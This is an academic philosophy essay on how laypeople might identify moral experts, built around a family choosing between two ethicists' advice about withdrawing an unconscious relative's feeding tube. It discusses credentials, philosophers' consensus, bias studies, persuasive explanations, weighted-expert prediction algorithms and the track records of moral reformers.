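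Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, makes a similar-sounding claim about power. He grants that some people know better than others what a state ought to do, and his argument allows that some of us may know who they are. But he denies that their knowledge entitles them to rule. In his view, political authority needs a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, a class that excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many mistaken people. For any proposed choice of experts, someone with a qualified point of view will object. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, adds that when we form our own opinions about justice, we may each use whatever sources we think best. Helen's family could therefore know that Adler is wise and be right to follow him, although his wisdom would not justify a government in imposing his verdicts on families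 who trust Brandt. By contrast, if the numbered argument is sound, the family can't know that Adler is wise.

The argument also does not make moral testimony worthless. Brandt may tell the family something about Helen's condition or her past that changes their minds, or give them a reason they can assess once they hear it. Either can help even if they do not know that he is an expert. The argument applies only when they would take his word on the moral question itself.

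Being unable to identify moral experts does not mean that everyone's moral opinion deserves equal weight. McGrath used the identification problem in 2008 to argue that our beliefs on hotly contested moral questions are not knowledge, because we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves. Sherman replies that even if we can't identify experts, we may have reason to think that some people are more likely to be mistaken. He adds that giving everyone equal credence would require us to follow large majorities. He tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but he would then have to become confident that it is wrong, because a 2014 Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans think so.

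McGrath later accepted, in reply to the philosopher Nathan King, that the abolitionists had good reason to believe that financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. An onlooker could accept this without deciding whether slavery was wrong, because we know that financial interests distort judgment on subjects where we can check the answers. Helen's family could reason in the same way if Brandt's clinic earned money for every day she remained there. They would then have grounds to discount his advice, but no evidence that Adler's was good. McGrath challenged her critics to name a current controversy in which one side so clearly depends on bias, false information or bad arguments, and Sherman proposes same-sex marriage and the equal treatment of women.

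The numbered argument also combines two different claims. Identifying an expert is supposed to be impossible for people with poor moral judgment, and possible but pointless for people with good judgment. An independent check would disprove the first claim, since even people with no moral judgment could use it. It would not answer the second, because people with good judgment could recognize an expert without it. To answer the second claim, one would have to show that people with good judgment can still learn something from an expert. Helen's sister, for example, might recognize careful moral thinking when she hears it, yet be too exhausted and too close to the case to do it herself.

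Identifying a moral expert may be pointless for one person but useful to another. A hospice nurse with excellent moral judgment may not need Adler's advice, but she could tell the family that he is worth listening to. Her recommendation would help them only if they had some reason to trust her judgment.

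## Credentials, consensus and good arguments as signs of moral expertise

The couple with the cracked wall could ask who had trained each surveyor, how many others agreed, who stood to gain and which surveyor argued better, without having to judge the clay themselves. Helen's family can ask the same about Adler and Brandt. If the answers are good evidence of who is more reliable on hard moral questions, the family has the independent check that the sceptic says nobody can have.

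In 2012 the philosopher Martin Hoffmann applied the criteria that epistemologists had developed for the empirical sciences to ethics, and concluded that none of them is suitable for identifying moral experts. He admitted that this seems implausible, because people treated as moral experts have an important role in ethics committees and public debates. His answer, quoted by Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018) in *Moral Expertise*, was that ethics experts work out the logical structure of difficult moral problems and the facts on which they depend, and that this gives them no access to moral knowledge that others lack. Keith Dowding takes a similar view of the agencies that advise governments and hospitals on ethics. He thinks we should accept their advice, but not because their members know better than we do what is moral.

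Hoffmann's experts resemble Mintz-Woo's weak experts, and the usual criteria can identify such people, since an examiner can check whether an argument is valid without accepting its premises. But Hoffmann's answer leaves the family with no evidence about whether the experts' verdicts are correct only if skill in analyzing moral problems has little to do with solving them correctly. An argument in *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) challenges that assumption by claiming that if philosophers understand moral problems better than other people, then, all else being equal, they also judge them better. On that view, evidence of understanding is indirect evidence of reliability.

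Better reasoning makes a person more reliable if her premises are roughly right, but it may lead her further astray if they are not. Watson and Guidry-Grimes imagine someone who masters the concepts and methods of creation science and reasons well within it. Her skill would be of little use to a biologist because her premises are false.

### Credentials

Suppose Adler has a doctorate in moral philosophy. His examiners judged whether his thesis was original, careful and well informed. They did not have to agree with it, and could also have passed a thesis defending Brandt's view of feeding tubes. The doctorate is good evidence that Adler knows the main arguments and can spot a bad one, but not that his examiners thought his conclusions true.

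Hospital ethicists have a more specialized credential, a certification in health care ethics consultation from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, their largest professional body in the United States. Watson and Guidry-Grimes are clinical ethicists who believe that some of their colleagues are moral experts, but in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* they say that the certifying exam tests only minimal knowledge. They compare it with the American medical licensing exams, which nobody takes to be strong evidence of how good a doctor is. If Brandt has passed the ethics exam, he presumably knows who may decide for an unconscious patient and what the hospital must tell that person. Someone who didn't know these things would be a bad adviser, so the certificate rules some people out.

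The society has changed its guidelines on how much authority consultants have. The 1998 edition warned against giving them special standing in ethical decisions because they might displace patients and doctors. The 2011 edition allows that a consultant may sometimes be justified in calling a plan of care unethical or in recommending a single course of action. An exam that tested whether consultants get such recommendations right would need an answer key for hard cases. Iltis and Sheehan argue that an ethics expert is an expert in knowing what ought to be done, and that any account of this expertise has to specify what moral truth is and how we come to know it. An exam board that adopted such an account would be taking sides in the disputes that its candidates are supposed to help with.

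Most philosophers nevertheless believe that philosophical training and experience help people acquire moral expertise. In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey that Bina and colleagues cite, the vast majority of the 4,087 respondents, from 96 countries, held this view. Respondents commonly thought that skill in analyzing moral questions goes together with skill in judging them.

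The survey had many respondents in many countries, so it is good evidence of what the profession thinks, if those who answered are typical. But it did not test how well they judged moral cases. Their answers were also associated with their age, whether they worked in moral philosophy, their involvement in public life and their ties to the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking countries. These associations make it harder to interpret the majority view as a response to shared evidence.

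Vogelstein (2015), in *The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise*, argues that bioethicists' moral views are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal, and his argument does not depend on what philosophers think of themselves. If he is right, a credential that picks out bioethicists also picks out people whose moral views are more likely to be correct, even though no examiner has graded those views. Similarly, a record of regular eye tests makes a witness's testimony more credible, although it is not evidence about the crime itself.

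Lohmar gives the most detailed argument that moral philosophers are more reliable on moral questions than the average person. He imagines an average person who wonders how much she ought to give to charity. He supposes that she already knows as much as any philosopher about what charities do, so any improvement must be in her moral judgment. He then changes her situation in three steps. First, she gets much more time to think, so she can weigh considerations against each other and check herself for bias. Second, she gains access to what others have written about the question and the skill to assess their arguments. Third, she presents her view to people with the same training, who raise objections until her view can withstand them. Lohmar thinks each step should make her significantly more reliable. By the end she has all the advantages of a moral philosopher, so moral philosophers should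 also be more reliable than she was at the start.

Lohmar thinks it unlikely that philosophers have biases that cancel these gains, since the biases would have to be both peculiar to philosophers and very strong. He suggests that even if philosophers are more prone than others to look for support for what they already believe, their colleagues' criticism makes up for it. That reply is weaker if the colleagues share the bias, as they may if people with certain moral outlooks are more likely to study philosophy.

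Even if Lohmar and Vogelstein are right, credentials may not tell the family much. Suppose that Adler is trained and gets 70 per cent of hard cases right, and that Brandt is untrained and gets 60 per cent right. Assume that each question has two possible answers and that their mistakes are unconnected. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is Adler is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61

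That is better than chance, though few families would stake Helen's life on it. If Brandt has the same training as Adler, the probability goes back to 0.5. Vogelstein thinks bioethicists' greater reliability is useful in relatively few cases. He puts more emphasis on their role in correcting the moral misconceptions of doctors and nurses.

Cholbi sets a higher standard by requiring experts to know the correct moral theory. If utilitarianism is true, an expert must be a utilitarian and use the theory to support her advice. Universities don't award doctorates for holding the correct theory, so on Cholbi's account a philosophy credential doesn't certify the knowledge that makes someone an expert.

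The philosopher Dien Ho denies that experts need the correct theory. He points out that quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, but nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists. Cholbi has two replies. First, rival physical theories can coexist because they agree about what we will observe, whereas people consult moral experts when they disagree about the verdicts themselves, which are the moral counterpart of observations. Second, a moral theory is supposed to explain why verdicts are true, not just predict them. The second reply seems weaker if all we want from an expert is a true answer, because Ramanujan could give true answers in mathematics without a proof. The first is harder to answer, at least for hard cases. It also suggests testing whether people who hold different moral theories in fact give the same advice.

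### Consensus

Moral philosophers do not agree on a theory. Mintz-Woo cites David Bourget and David Chalmers's PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers. In the 2020 survey, about 32 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned toward *deontology*, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. About 31 per cent favored *consequentialism*, which judges acts by their results, and 37 per cent favored *virtue ethics*, which starts from what a good person would do. Respondents also disagreed about some practical questions. About 48 per cent thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products, while about 45 per cent thought we should give up at least the meat.

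Clear majorities agreed on other practical questions. About 82 per cent said that abortion in the first three months of pregnancy is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 13 per cent said it is not. About three quarters rejected capital punishment. If each of these philosophers had reached a verdict independently and was somewhat more likely than not to be right, majorities of this size among nearly 1,800 respondents would almost certainly be right.

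The philosophers surveyed clearly did not judge independently. They study with one another, read the same articles and apply for the same jobs, and most of them worked in a fairly small group of countries. As with Barnett's strut-watchers, people's opinions can fail to be independent even if nobody copies anyone else, because they all learned the same method. A majority could also come from who goes into philosophy. One could check for this, without knowing whether abortion is permissible, by comparing philosophers with other people of the same age, education, religion and nationality. If the two groups gave the same answers, the philosophers' majority would be no evidence that philosophical training leads to that view.

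Agreement between people from different moral traditions should be stronger evidence of expertise. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe their own department at an American medical school. One ethicist there is a neo-Kantian deontologist, another is a *particularist*, who thinks that moral judgment does not consist in applying principles, a third is a pragmatist, and the last refuses to commit to any approach. They trained in very different places, but in the vast majority of their consultations they agree on what matters in the case and on what to recommend. Watson and Guidry-Grimes conclude that a clinical ethicist's competence does not depend on having the right theory, which contradicts Cholbi.

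Frequent agreement can tell an observer something about reliability even if the observer has no opinion about any of the cases. The formula for how often Adler and the family agree also applies, on the same assumptions, to two advisers. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two people judge yes-or-no moral questions independently, each with the same probability p of being right, and they agree 82 per cent of the time, then p must be either 0.9 or 0.1. The agreement rate can't show which, because two people who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as two who are nearly always right. To rule out 0.1, we need an assumption like Lohmar's that ordinary people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions. Most people would grant this, but it is a moral assumption, so the check is not completely independent of moral judgement.

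The calculation also depends on the advisers' mistakes being independent, and it is hard to tell whether the four ethicists' mistakes are. Watson and Guidry-Grimes list points on which clinical ethicists agree, including that patients who are capable of deciding may refuse any treatment and that someone who decides for a patient should say what the patient would have wanted. American ethicists learn these rules as part of the job, whatever theory they hold, and all four members of the department find the same set of bioethical principles enlightening. Their four theories may therefore have little to do with their agreement. If they agree because they apply the same rules, a second opinion from that department adds little to the first.

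The rules also give the least guidance in Helen's case, because nobody can tell what she would have wanted. The ethicists might agree on who should decide and how to hold the discussion, but their usual agreement is no reason to expect them all to make the same recommendation about the tube. Cholbi's first reply to Ho therefore still holds in the cases where a family most wants an expert.

Agreement across traditions would be more convincing if it went against what one of them teaches. Suppose Brandt, who believes that every living person is owed food and water, examined Helen's case and said her family may remove the tube. We would expect someone with his beliefs to say this rarely. If he would say it in one in five cases where removal is permissible, but in only one in fifty where it is not, his saying it is ten times as likely if removal is permissible. A family who had thought the two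 possibilities equally likely should now be about 91 per cent confident that they may remove the tube. If Adler would approve removal in almost any case, his approval should raise their confidence far less. This calculation assumes that Brandt departs from his tradition in response to the truth. He might instead do so from exhaustion or a wish to please, so the family should ask him what changed his mind.

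### Interests, biases and conduct

The family can investigate some sources of bias without any moral expertise, for example by asking who employs the consultant and how the employer judges his work. Watson and Guidry-Grimes warn that the standard hospital measures of quality some clinical ethicists have begun to use, such as how long patients stay, can be misleading and even harmful. If a hospital judged its ethicists by how soon patients leave, a recommendation to stop Helen's feeding would be weaker evidence than the same recommendation from someone with nothing to gain.

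A bias that affects everyone in the profession is harder to discover, but experimenters have found one. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of imaginary moral cases in different orders. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other he can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. The order should not affect what is permissible, but it affected judgments by a similar amount in all three groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the questions at issue, and making participants stop and reflect did not reduce them.

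Professional philosophers have known both trolley cases for years and have had plenty of time to compare them, so it is hard to defend their answers by saying that the first case draws attention to something that matters in the second. Whichever answer is right, anyone who would call an act permissible after seeing the cases in one order and wrong after seeing them in the other must be mistaken once. The studies are evidence that training does little to steady a philosopher's immediate judgment of a case. They do less damage to Lohmar's argument, which depends heavily on criticism from colleagues, because the participants answered on their own. A family should probably put more weight on views that an adviser has defended against critics than on his first reaction to their story.

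Non-experts might also look at how the advisers behave. Cholbi doubted in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007) that this would help them, and the evidence about ethicists' conduct makes behaviour look like an even weaker sign of expertise. In 2014 Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust compared 198 professors of ethics with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, charitable giving, blood and organ donation, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against direct evidence of what the professors did. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight.

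Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other fields. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other fields.

Ethicists may be no better than other people at moral judgment and behave accordingly, or they may judge better but not act on it. The study cannot show which explanation is correct, partly because Schwitzgebel and Rust had to concentrate on conduct that most people would call good or bad. How promptly someone answers emails is little evidence of how well she would judge Helen's case. But if the second explanation is correct, a family who chose advisers by their conduct would overlook people with better judgment.

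Julia Driver's distinction between three kinds of moral expert helps explain how this could happen. According to Cholbi, she separates moral experts into people who are especially good at reaching correct moral judgments, people who act especially well, and people with special insight into the nature of morality. Cholbi compares them to a fluent speaker of a language, a grammarian and a poet, whose abilities need not go together. Conduct is direct evidence that someone acts well, and a doctorate is direct evidence that she understands the nature of morality, but neither is direct evidence that she judges cases correctly.

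The family can still judge from an adviser's conduct whether the adviser is honest. Driver remarks that Satan might know more about morality than anyone, but that taking his advice would be unwise because he might lie. A family who learned that Adler had deceived other patients' relatives would have good reason to ignore him, however much he knew.

### Arguments and explanations

Driver has also suggested that we recognize a moral expert much as we recognize a good critic, by how convincing her explanations are. She notes that most people accept experts more readily in aesthetics than in ethics, and let art critics guide them to films and exhibitions. A critic may say that a film's ending feels false because the heroine forgives her brother for no reason we have seen. A viewer who had only felt dissatisfied can watch the ending again and find that this was what bothered him. After several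 experiences like this, he trusts the critic about films he hasn't seen, although he could not have written her reviews.

The comparison helps explain how people often choose moral advisers. Adler might ask the family why they would switch off a ventilator that did Helen no good but keep the feeding tube. They may realize that they had been thinking of the tube as a meal and the ventilator as a machine, and that they cannot say why this should matter. Goldman's direct justification seldom helps people choose a surveyor, but it is more often available in ethics, because an argument about feeding tubes may start from a judgment about ventilators that the family already accepts and use no esoteric premises.

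If Adler's argument convinces the family, they do not need to know that he is an expert, because they would have the same reason to accept the conclusion if they had read the argument in an anonymous pamphlet. Driver's proposal matters more where the explanation does not settle the question. Adler may say that the ventilator comparison helps but does not decide the case, and that on balance he would stop the feeding. To accept this on his word, the family has to infer from the explanations they could follow that his judgment is also good where they cannot follow it.

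That inference works only to the extent that people with true views can produce convincing explanations more often than people with false views. Brandt could ask the family whether they would stop giving water by spoon to an unconscious relative who could still swallow. If they say no, he can ask what difference a tube makes. Many people would find that as convincing as Adler's question, but at most one of the two men is right about Helen. If able defenders of both positions can always find a striking comparison, the family will side with whichever adviser they heard last. Order effects like those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found would make this worse, since each comparison affects how the next one strikes the family.

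The critic also has an advantage over the moral adviser, because she can send the viewer back to the film. If her account of the ending is wrong, he may notice that the heroine did have a reason. Adler can only send the family back to their own sense of what is right. If they grew up with a serious moral error, the explanations that move them most may be the ones that appeal to it. A slaveholder would presumably have found a defense of slavery more convincing than an attack on it. Some philosophers would say that film criticism is no different, because a critic is good if she helps people enjoy films, whether or not there is a truth about their endings. On that view the comparison doesn't help the family, who want to know whether stopping is wrong and not merely which answer they will be comfortable with.

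Choosing an adviser by explanations can also lead the family to pass over a good one for a worse judge who talks well. Cholbi describes a follower of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a particularist who denies that there are defensible moral principles. On Dancy's view, a fact that counts against one act, such as that it causes harm, may play a different role in another. Cholbi argues that even if such a person had excellent moral knowledge, novices would not know how far to trust her, because she could not appeal to principles or use generalizations and counterexamples in the usual way. The family would also overlook someone like Julie, who is reliably kind but can say little about why she acts as she does.

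### What each sign can still support

The family should not treat these signs as independent evidence, because studying philosophy gives a person a doctorate, practice in explaining her views and some of the opinions that most philosophers hold. If Adler has a doctorate, his skill at explaining his views and his agreement with other philosophers may add little. Evidence about who pays him comes from a different source, so it counts separately, as does agreement from someone in a tradition that usually opposes him.

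Each sign is still useful. A doctorate or a certificate gives the family a reason to bring Adler their own arguments and ask him to find the flaws. Agreement among ethicists from several traditions gives the family a reason to accept that only certain people may decide for Helen, even if they don't know the theory behind it. A conflict of interest or a record of dishonesty can rule an adviser out. An explanation may show the family something they had missed, which they can judge for themselves. None of this favors Adler over Brandt if both men are trained, honest, independent and articulate. The family would have to compare how the two men's past advice turned out.

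## Whether moral advice can build a track record

Comparing Adler's and Brandt's track records would help Helen's family if a later event, like Goldman's eclipse, could show everyone whose advice had been right. No event seems able to do this for a pure moral question, because later events only add non-moral facts, and the two men could accept all of them and still disagree.

A later discovery sometimes overturns a verdict. For example, Adler might advise a family to stop feeding a patient, and doctors might later find that the patient had been conscious all along. But in that case the family was missing a fact, so the question was not purely moral.

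### How a record changes whom we trust

Computer scientists study a similar problem called *prediction with expert advice*. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a forecaster who must answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Before each answer she hears from several experts, where "expert" means any source of advice, good or bad. She starts by giving every expert the same weight. Her probability of answering yes is the share of the total weight held by the experts who say yes.

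When she learns the true answer, she adjusts the weights. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on machine learning, gives the rule in its plain form:

new weight = old weight × exp(−ηL)

She then divides the weights by their sum so that they add to 1. L is the expert's loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The learning rate η is a positive number that controls how much a mistake lowers an expert's weight. If η is 0.5, and one surveyor has been wrong about three of ten houses and another about five, their weights are in the proportion exp(−1.5) to exp(−2.5), or about 0.22 to 0.08, so the better surveyor has 73 per cent of the weight.

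The forecaster needs no knowledge of the subject. With a suitable η, she makes on average at most √((n/2) ln N) more mistakes than the best of N experts over n questions, which is about 34 for ten experts and a thousand questions. If one expert never errs, she can do even better by dropping each expert at his first mistake and following the majority of those who remain. Each mistake she makes then eliminates at least half of the remaining experts, so with 64 experts she makes at most six.

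Castro and colleagues consider forecasters who do not always see the outcome. When the forecaster does not see it, she leaves every weight as it was. The loss still occurs, but she can't learn from it. If she never saw an outcome, Adler and Brandt would still have half the weight each after a thousand families, and she would have to toss a coin whenever they disagreed.

Seeing a few outcomes helps, but slowly. Castro and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, a forecaster who faces n questions, consults N experts and sees only m outcomes makes on average at least cn√(ln(N − 1)/m) more mistakes than the best expert, where c is a constant. The minimum excess per question shrinks as she checks more answers, but it doesn't depend on how many questions she faces. She must check four times as many answers to halve it. Learning whom to trust is easier if one expert is clearly better than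 the rest on every question.

It also matters which answers she checks. In the method that Castro and colleagues propose, the forecaster looks up an answer with probability close to 4x(1 − x) when η is small, where x is the share of the weight behind yes. The probability is close to 1 when the weight is evenly split, about 0.19 when it is split 95 to 5, and close to 0 when all the experts agree. If they all give the same answer, they all have the same loss, so their relative weights don't change. Easy cases therefore don't help Helen's family, who need cases where Adler and Brandt disagreed and the answer has since become clear.

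### Reading the lives of people who took the advice

Riaz, a moral philosopher, argued in 2021 that such cases are common. Suppose a shopkeeper has hidden his debts from his wife for years and asks his aunt whether he has to confess. She says he must. He tells his wife, they have a terrible month, and a year later they are running the shop together and he can sleep again. If nothing else important changed in that year, the neighbours have some reason to think the aunt was right. They rely on ordinary beliefs, such as that secrets strain a marriage, and on what they know about this couple. Riaz calls these changes in advisees' lives *Feedback* and regards them as an independent check on moral advice.

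One good outcome proves little, but if the aunt has advised thirty people and most of their lives improved in this way, luck is a poor explanation. Riaz holds that the adviser's moral knowledge best explains so much correct advice. The neighbours would then have reason to trust the aunt about the next problem too.

The neighbours do use moral judgment, since they assume that an honest marriage is better than a frightened one. Riaz replies that this judgment is too elementary to make the adviser redundant. That seems right, because the shopkeeper also knew that an honest marriage is better and still couldn't decide what to do. Judging an answer afterwards was easier than finding one beforehand, which is a counterexample to the redundancy premise.

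The shopkeeper found his question hard, but it was not one that divides thoughtful people. Most people who knew the couple well would probably have given the aunt's answer. Riaz objects that nobody has argued that an independent check must work for hard cases, and it need not do so for people in the shopkeeper's position. Riaz's examples come from a traditional community where people know their advisers and one another's affairs. A hospital ethicist who meets a family twice does not learn how the advice turned out unless someone follows up with the family.

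Judging moral advice by its results is harder when doing right is bad for the person who does it, which Riaz accepts is often the case. Suppose an accountant asks the aunt whether to report his employer's fraud. She says yes, and he loses his job and then his house. Neighbours who judged her advice by how his life went would count this against her. They could excuse her by saying that he was right to report the fraud whatever the consequences for him, but then they would be judging her advice by their own view of the case rather than by what happened to him.

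Improvements in clients' lives can count for or against a moral adviser, depending on the kind of question. Suppose that for ordinary family troubles, lives improve after 60 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice. Each improvement then multiplies the odds in the adviser's favour by 1.5, and five improvements multiply them by about 7.6. For questions where duty requires a large sacrifice, lives might improve after 30 per cent of right advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice. Each improvement would then halve the odds, and an adviser with a string of contented clients would probably be telling people what they wanted to hear. Anyone judging the adviser by these results therefore has to know roughly how much morality tends to demand on each kind of question, which takes more than elementary moral knowledge.

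The advisee's fortunes also don't show what happens to other people. A slaveholder who was told that he might sell a child away from her mother could have prospered for the rest of his life. Looking at everyone the advice affects would expose his adviser, but only to an observer who already thinks that the child's suffering counts as much as the owner's profit, and many of his neighbours did not. The absence of protest is also weak evidence that nobody is being wronged because, as Peter Railton observed, long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens or withholds what custom had allowed them.

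Helen's case has both problems. Suppose the families who followed Adler have grieved and recovered, while the families who followed Brandt are exhausted and still drive to a nursing home every Sunday. Judged by how the families' lives went, Adler's advice was better. But Brandt never claimed his advice would be easier to live with. He thinks Adler's families wronged the patient, who is dead and has no later life in which the effects could show.

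The aunt's success might also come from understanding people. Riaz considers whether an adviser's non-moral knowledge alone could explain the record, and replies that practical advice must rest on some knowledge of what is good or right. That is true, but the aunt may need to know only that the marriage is worth saving, which the shopkeeper knew too. Her record is good evidence that she can predict how husbands and wives will react, but much weaker evidence about her judgment of feeding tubes.

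### Whether we need an independent check at all

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks the demand for an independent check is a mistake. Sliwa starts from ordinary cases. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more. Anna, a journalist about to leave for a war zone, can't decide whether avoiding her family's questions would be lying. All three ask a friend whose judgment they trust, and this seems sensible, although nobody has checked the friend's past verdicts against the moral facts.

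Sliwa objects to McGrath's suggestion that we would identify experts by how often they answer controversial questions correctly. Patients do not choose a doctor for their headaches by asking her how to cure cancer and checking her answer. If anyone could check the answer, the question would not be controversial. This is a fair objection to a test that uses unsolved questions, but patients have other tests. They can notice whether the headache goes away, and they can check the doctor's answers to questions that doctors settled long ago but laypeople still find difficult. It is hard to think of many moral questions that experts have settled but that still puzzle everyone else.

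Sliwa also points out that other kinds of judgment have no independent check. I trust a witness's eyesight and a mathematician's reasoning, though I can't test the first without using my own senses or the second without some mathematics. But these cases differ from moral judgment, because we can test our senses against one another and check simple sums by counting objects. Even a colour-blind person can find out whether other people see colours, by asking ten of them to sort the same socks separately and seeing that they make the same piles. Someone with no moral sense could run a similar test on easy cases, and would learn that almost anyone is a better judge than he is. Sliwa makes a similar point about Ron, an extremist who asks his rabbi whether he may kill a woman because he is angry with her. On hard cases, however, people disagree, so the test is less useful.

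Sliwa's most important argument is that we can't check our own moral judgment any better than we can check anyone else's. If Helen's family can't find out how often Adler has been right, they can't find out how often they have been right either. So this can't be a reason for them to rely on themselves instead of him.

The argument does refute anyone who tells the family to think for themselves on the grounds that they can't check Adler. Whether it makes Adler more trustworthy or the family less so depends on how we should treat a judgment that nobody can check. If we may trust it until something counts against it, the family may give some credit to their own leanings and to Adler's advice, but they must give the same credit to Brandt's, and the two recommendations cancel out. If we may not trust it, the family loses its own opinion along with the advice. In the forecaster's terms, Sliwa has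 added the family to the list as a third adviser, whose weight doesn't change either. People who consult only one friend may not notice the problem, but a family with two contradictory advisers can't avoid it.

Sliwa does not think the family could settle the matter by taking Adler's word. Suppose you buy what you think is a Monet, then learn that distinguished experts have argued for years about whether it is genuine. You can't just believe one of them, because you can't tell which is right. Sliwa thinks the same of Eleanor, who becomes a vegetarian on a friend's say-so, since reasonable and reliable people disagree about eating meat. The problem in both cases is controversy, not anything special about morality. But unlike Helen's family, the painting's owner may one day find out which experts were right. A chemist might find a pigment in it that nobody made until after Monet's death, and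 the owner would then know whom to believe next time.

Sliwa says that on less divisive questions, it is enough to have reason to think someone reliable on the matter at hand, for instance because we have seen her judge well before or someone we trust has recommended her. Sreenivasan, in *A plea for moral deference*, describes more exactly what a track record could consist of. He sets three conditions for evidence of someone's moral reliability: it must really be evidence, non-experts must be able to use it, and it must not be controversial. He thinks we can satisfy all three if we look at one virtue at a time.

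Anyone who has the concept of kindness knows that it is kind to help an old woman across the street, but people differ in how reliably they notice and do such things. A record of plainly kind acts can therefore distinguish people who would give the same opinions about textbook examples. Sreenivasan argues that someone more reliable about plain cases of kindness is probably also more reliable about subtler ones, because both call for sensitivity to the same considerations. The inference is reasonable, and it makes the neighbours' knowledge of an adviser useful. If they know that Brandt has been kind in a hundred small ways, the family should listen to him about what would be kind to Helen. The family would still have to decide how much kindness matters against everything else they owe her. Sreenivasan thinks few people are reliable about what is right all things considered, and he leaves open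 whether there is a good way to identify them.

### Being ahead of one's time

The people who condemned slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it now look right. In her conversation with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath adds that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. These questions divided people when the reformers answered them but are easy now. They are the kind of case a forecaster needs to build a track record, like an eclipse, which few people could predict but everyone can see.

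However, we grade the reformers by our own judgment that slavery was wrong. That is the same kind of judgment as theirs, so by definition it is not an independent check. It may still be useful, because we can be certain that slavery was wrong while having no idea what to do about Helen. If an adviser's contemporaries were divided on a question and we are not, our judgment may be good enough to grade her old verdicts without being good enough to replace her new ones. As with the shopkeeper, that avoids the redundancy premise.

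Later agreement with a moral reformer is a doubtful sign that she was right. An eclipse happens whatever astronomers persuade people to believe, but reformers help to form the opinions by which later generations judge them. If their opponents had won, our schoolbooks might praise the opponents' foresight instead. Goldman's test for agreement among experts applies here too, so we have to ask whether later generations were more likely to agree with a reformer if she was right than if she was wrong.

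In the case of slavery they probably were. Its defenders profited from it and supported it with false claims about the people they enslaved, and opinion changed as those supports weakened. Other changes are harder to interpret. McGrath remarks that Bentham reached his view of animals by reasoning abstractly from the importance of suffering, while American opinion of same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s because widely loved people came out as gay. Getting to know someone may correct a prejudice, but admiration for celebrities can also lead people to accept things that are wrong, so changing one's mind this way is a less reliable guide than correcting a factual mistake.

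Suppose that one moral writer in a hundred is an expert who gets contested questions right 80 per cent of the time, and that the others do no better than a coin toss. Each vindication multiplies the odds that a writer is an expert by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so it takes ten in a row to raise the odds from 1 to 99 to slightly better than even. Among a thousand writers, about one of the ten experts would be right on all ten questions, and about one of the 990 others would be too, by luck. A mistake multiplies the odds by 0.4, so it takes about two more vindications to make up for it.

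Few individuals have been vindicated on ten separate questions, but a school of thought might have been. Pierson lists slavery, prison reform, animal welfare, women's rights and gay rights as issues on which utilitarians were early, and asks whether this is some evidence that they are moral experts. McGrath answers that it does count in favour of their view, though we would have to compare the records of Kantians and virtue ethicists. These five successes are not independent, however, because most came from counting the suffering of those whom others ignored. They support utilitarians' judgment about whose interests matter, which may be a reason to listen to them about future generations, as Pierson suggests. They are less relevant to Helen's case, because both advisers think she matters.

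An honest record must also include failures. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers believed that eugenics was the next step in moral progress. Utilitarianism seems to imply that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, which nearly everyone rejects. McGrath imagines a utilitarian replying that we reject this only because he is ahead of us again. If he can always say this, nothing will ever count as his mistake, and the weight we give his judgment can only increase.

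McGrath has also proposed a personal version of this record. Suppose you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and more often than not I have come round to your view after further thought or experience. It may then be reasonable for me to think you are more likely to be right about the questions on which we still disagree. Helen's sister might have had this experience with a friend who is a hospice nurse. She should ask whether she came round because of what she later saw for herself or because the nurse wore her down, and how often the nurse has come round to her. If the sister changed her mind mostly through experiences that didn't involve the nurse, her record is better evidence than the fame of most reformers, because she can remember the disagreements that went the other way.

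These records tend to form late. While a wrong practice is still common, many otherwise good people take part in it, and McGrath notes that this is some evidence that it isn't wrong. So a reformer's contemporaries have reason to doubt her when they need her advice. Helen's family likewise has to decide which adviser to trust before later generations can show who was right.

### Verdicts that rest on predictions

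Much of the moral advice people ask for depends partly on factual predictions. Adler might tell a family to stop the feeding partly because stopping won't cause the patient distress and partly because families who continue come to regret it. Nurses can look for signs of distress, and someone can ask the families about regret five years later. If Adler keeps predicting regret that doesn't come, families should trust him less. An AI model that advised thousands of families could build a record of predictions much faster than he could, if anyone followed up with them.

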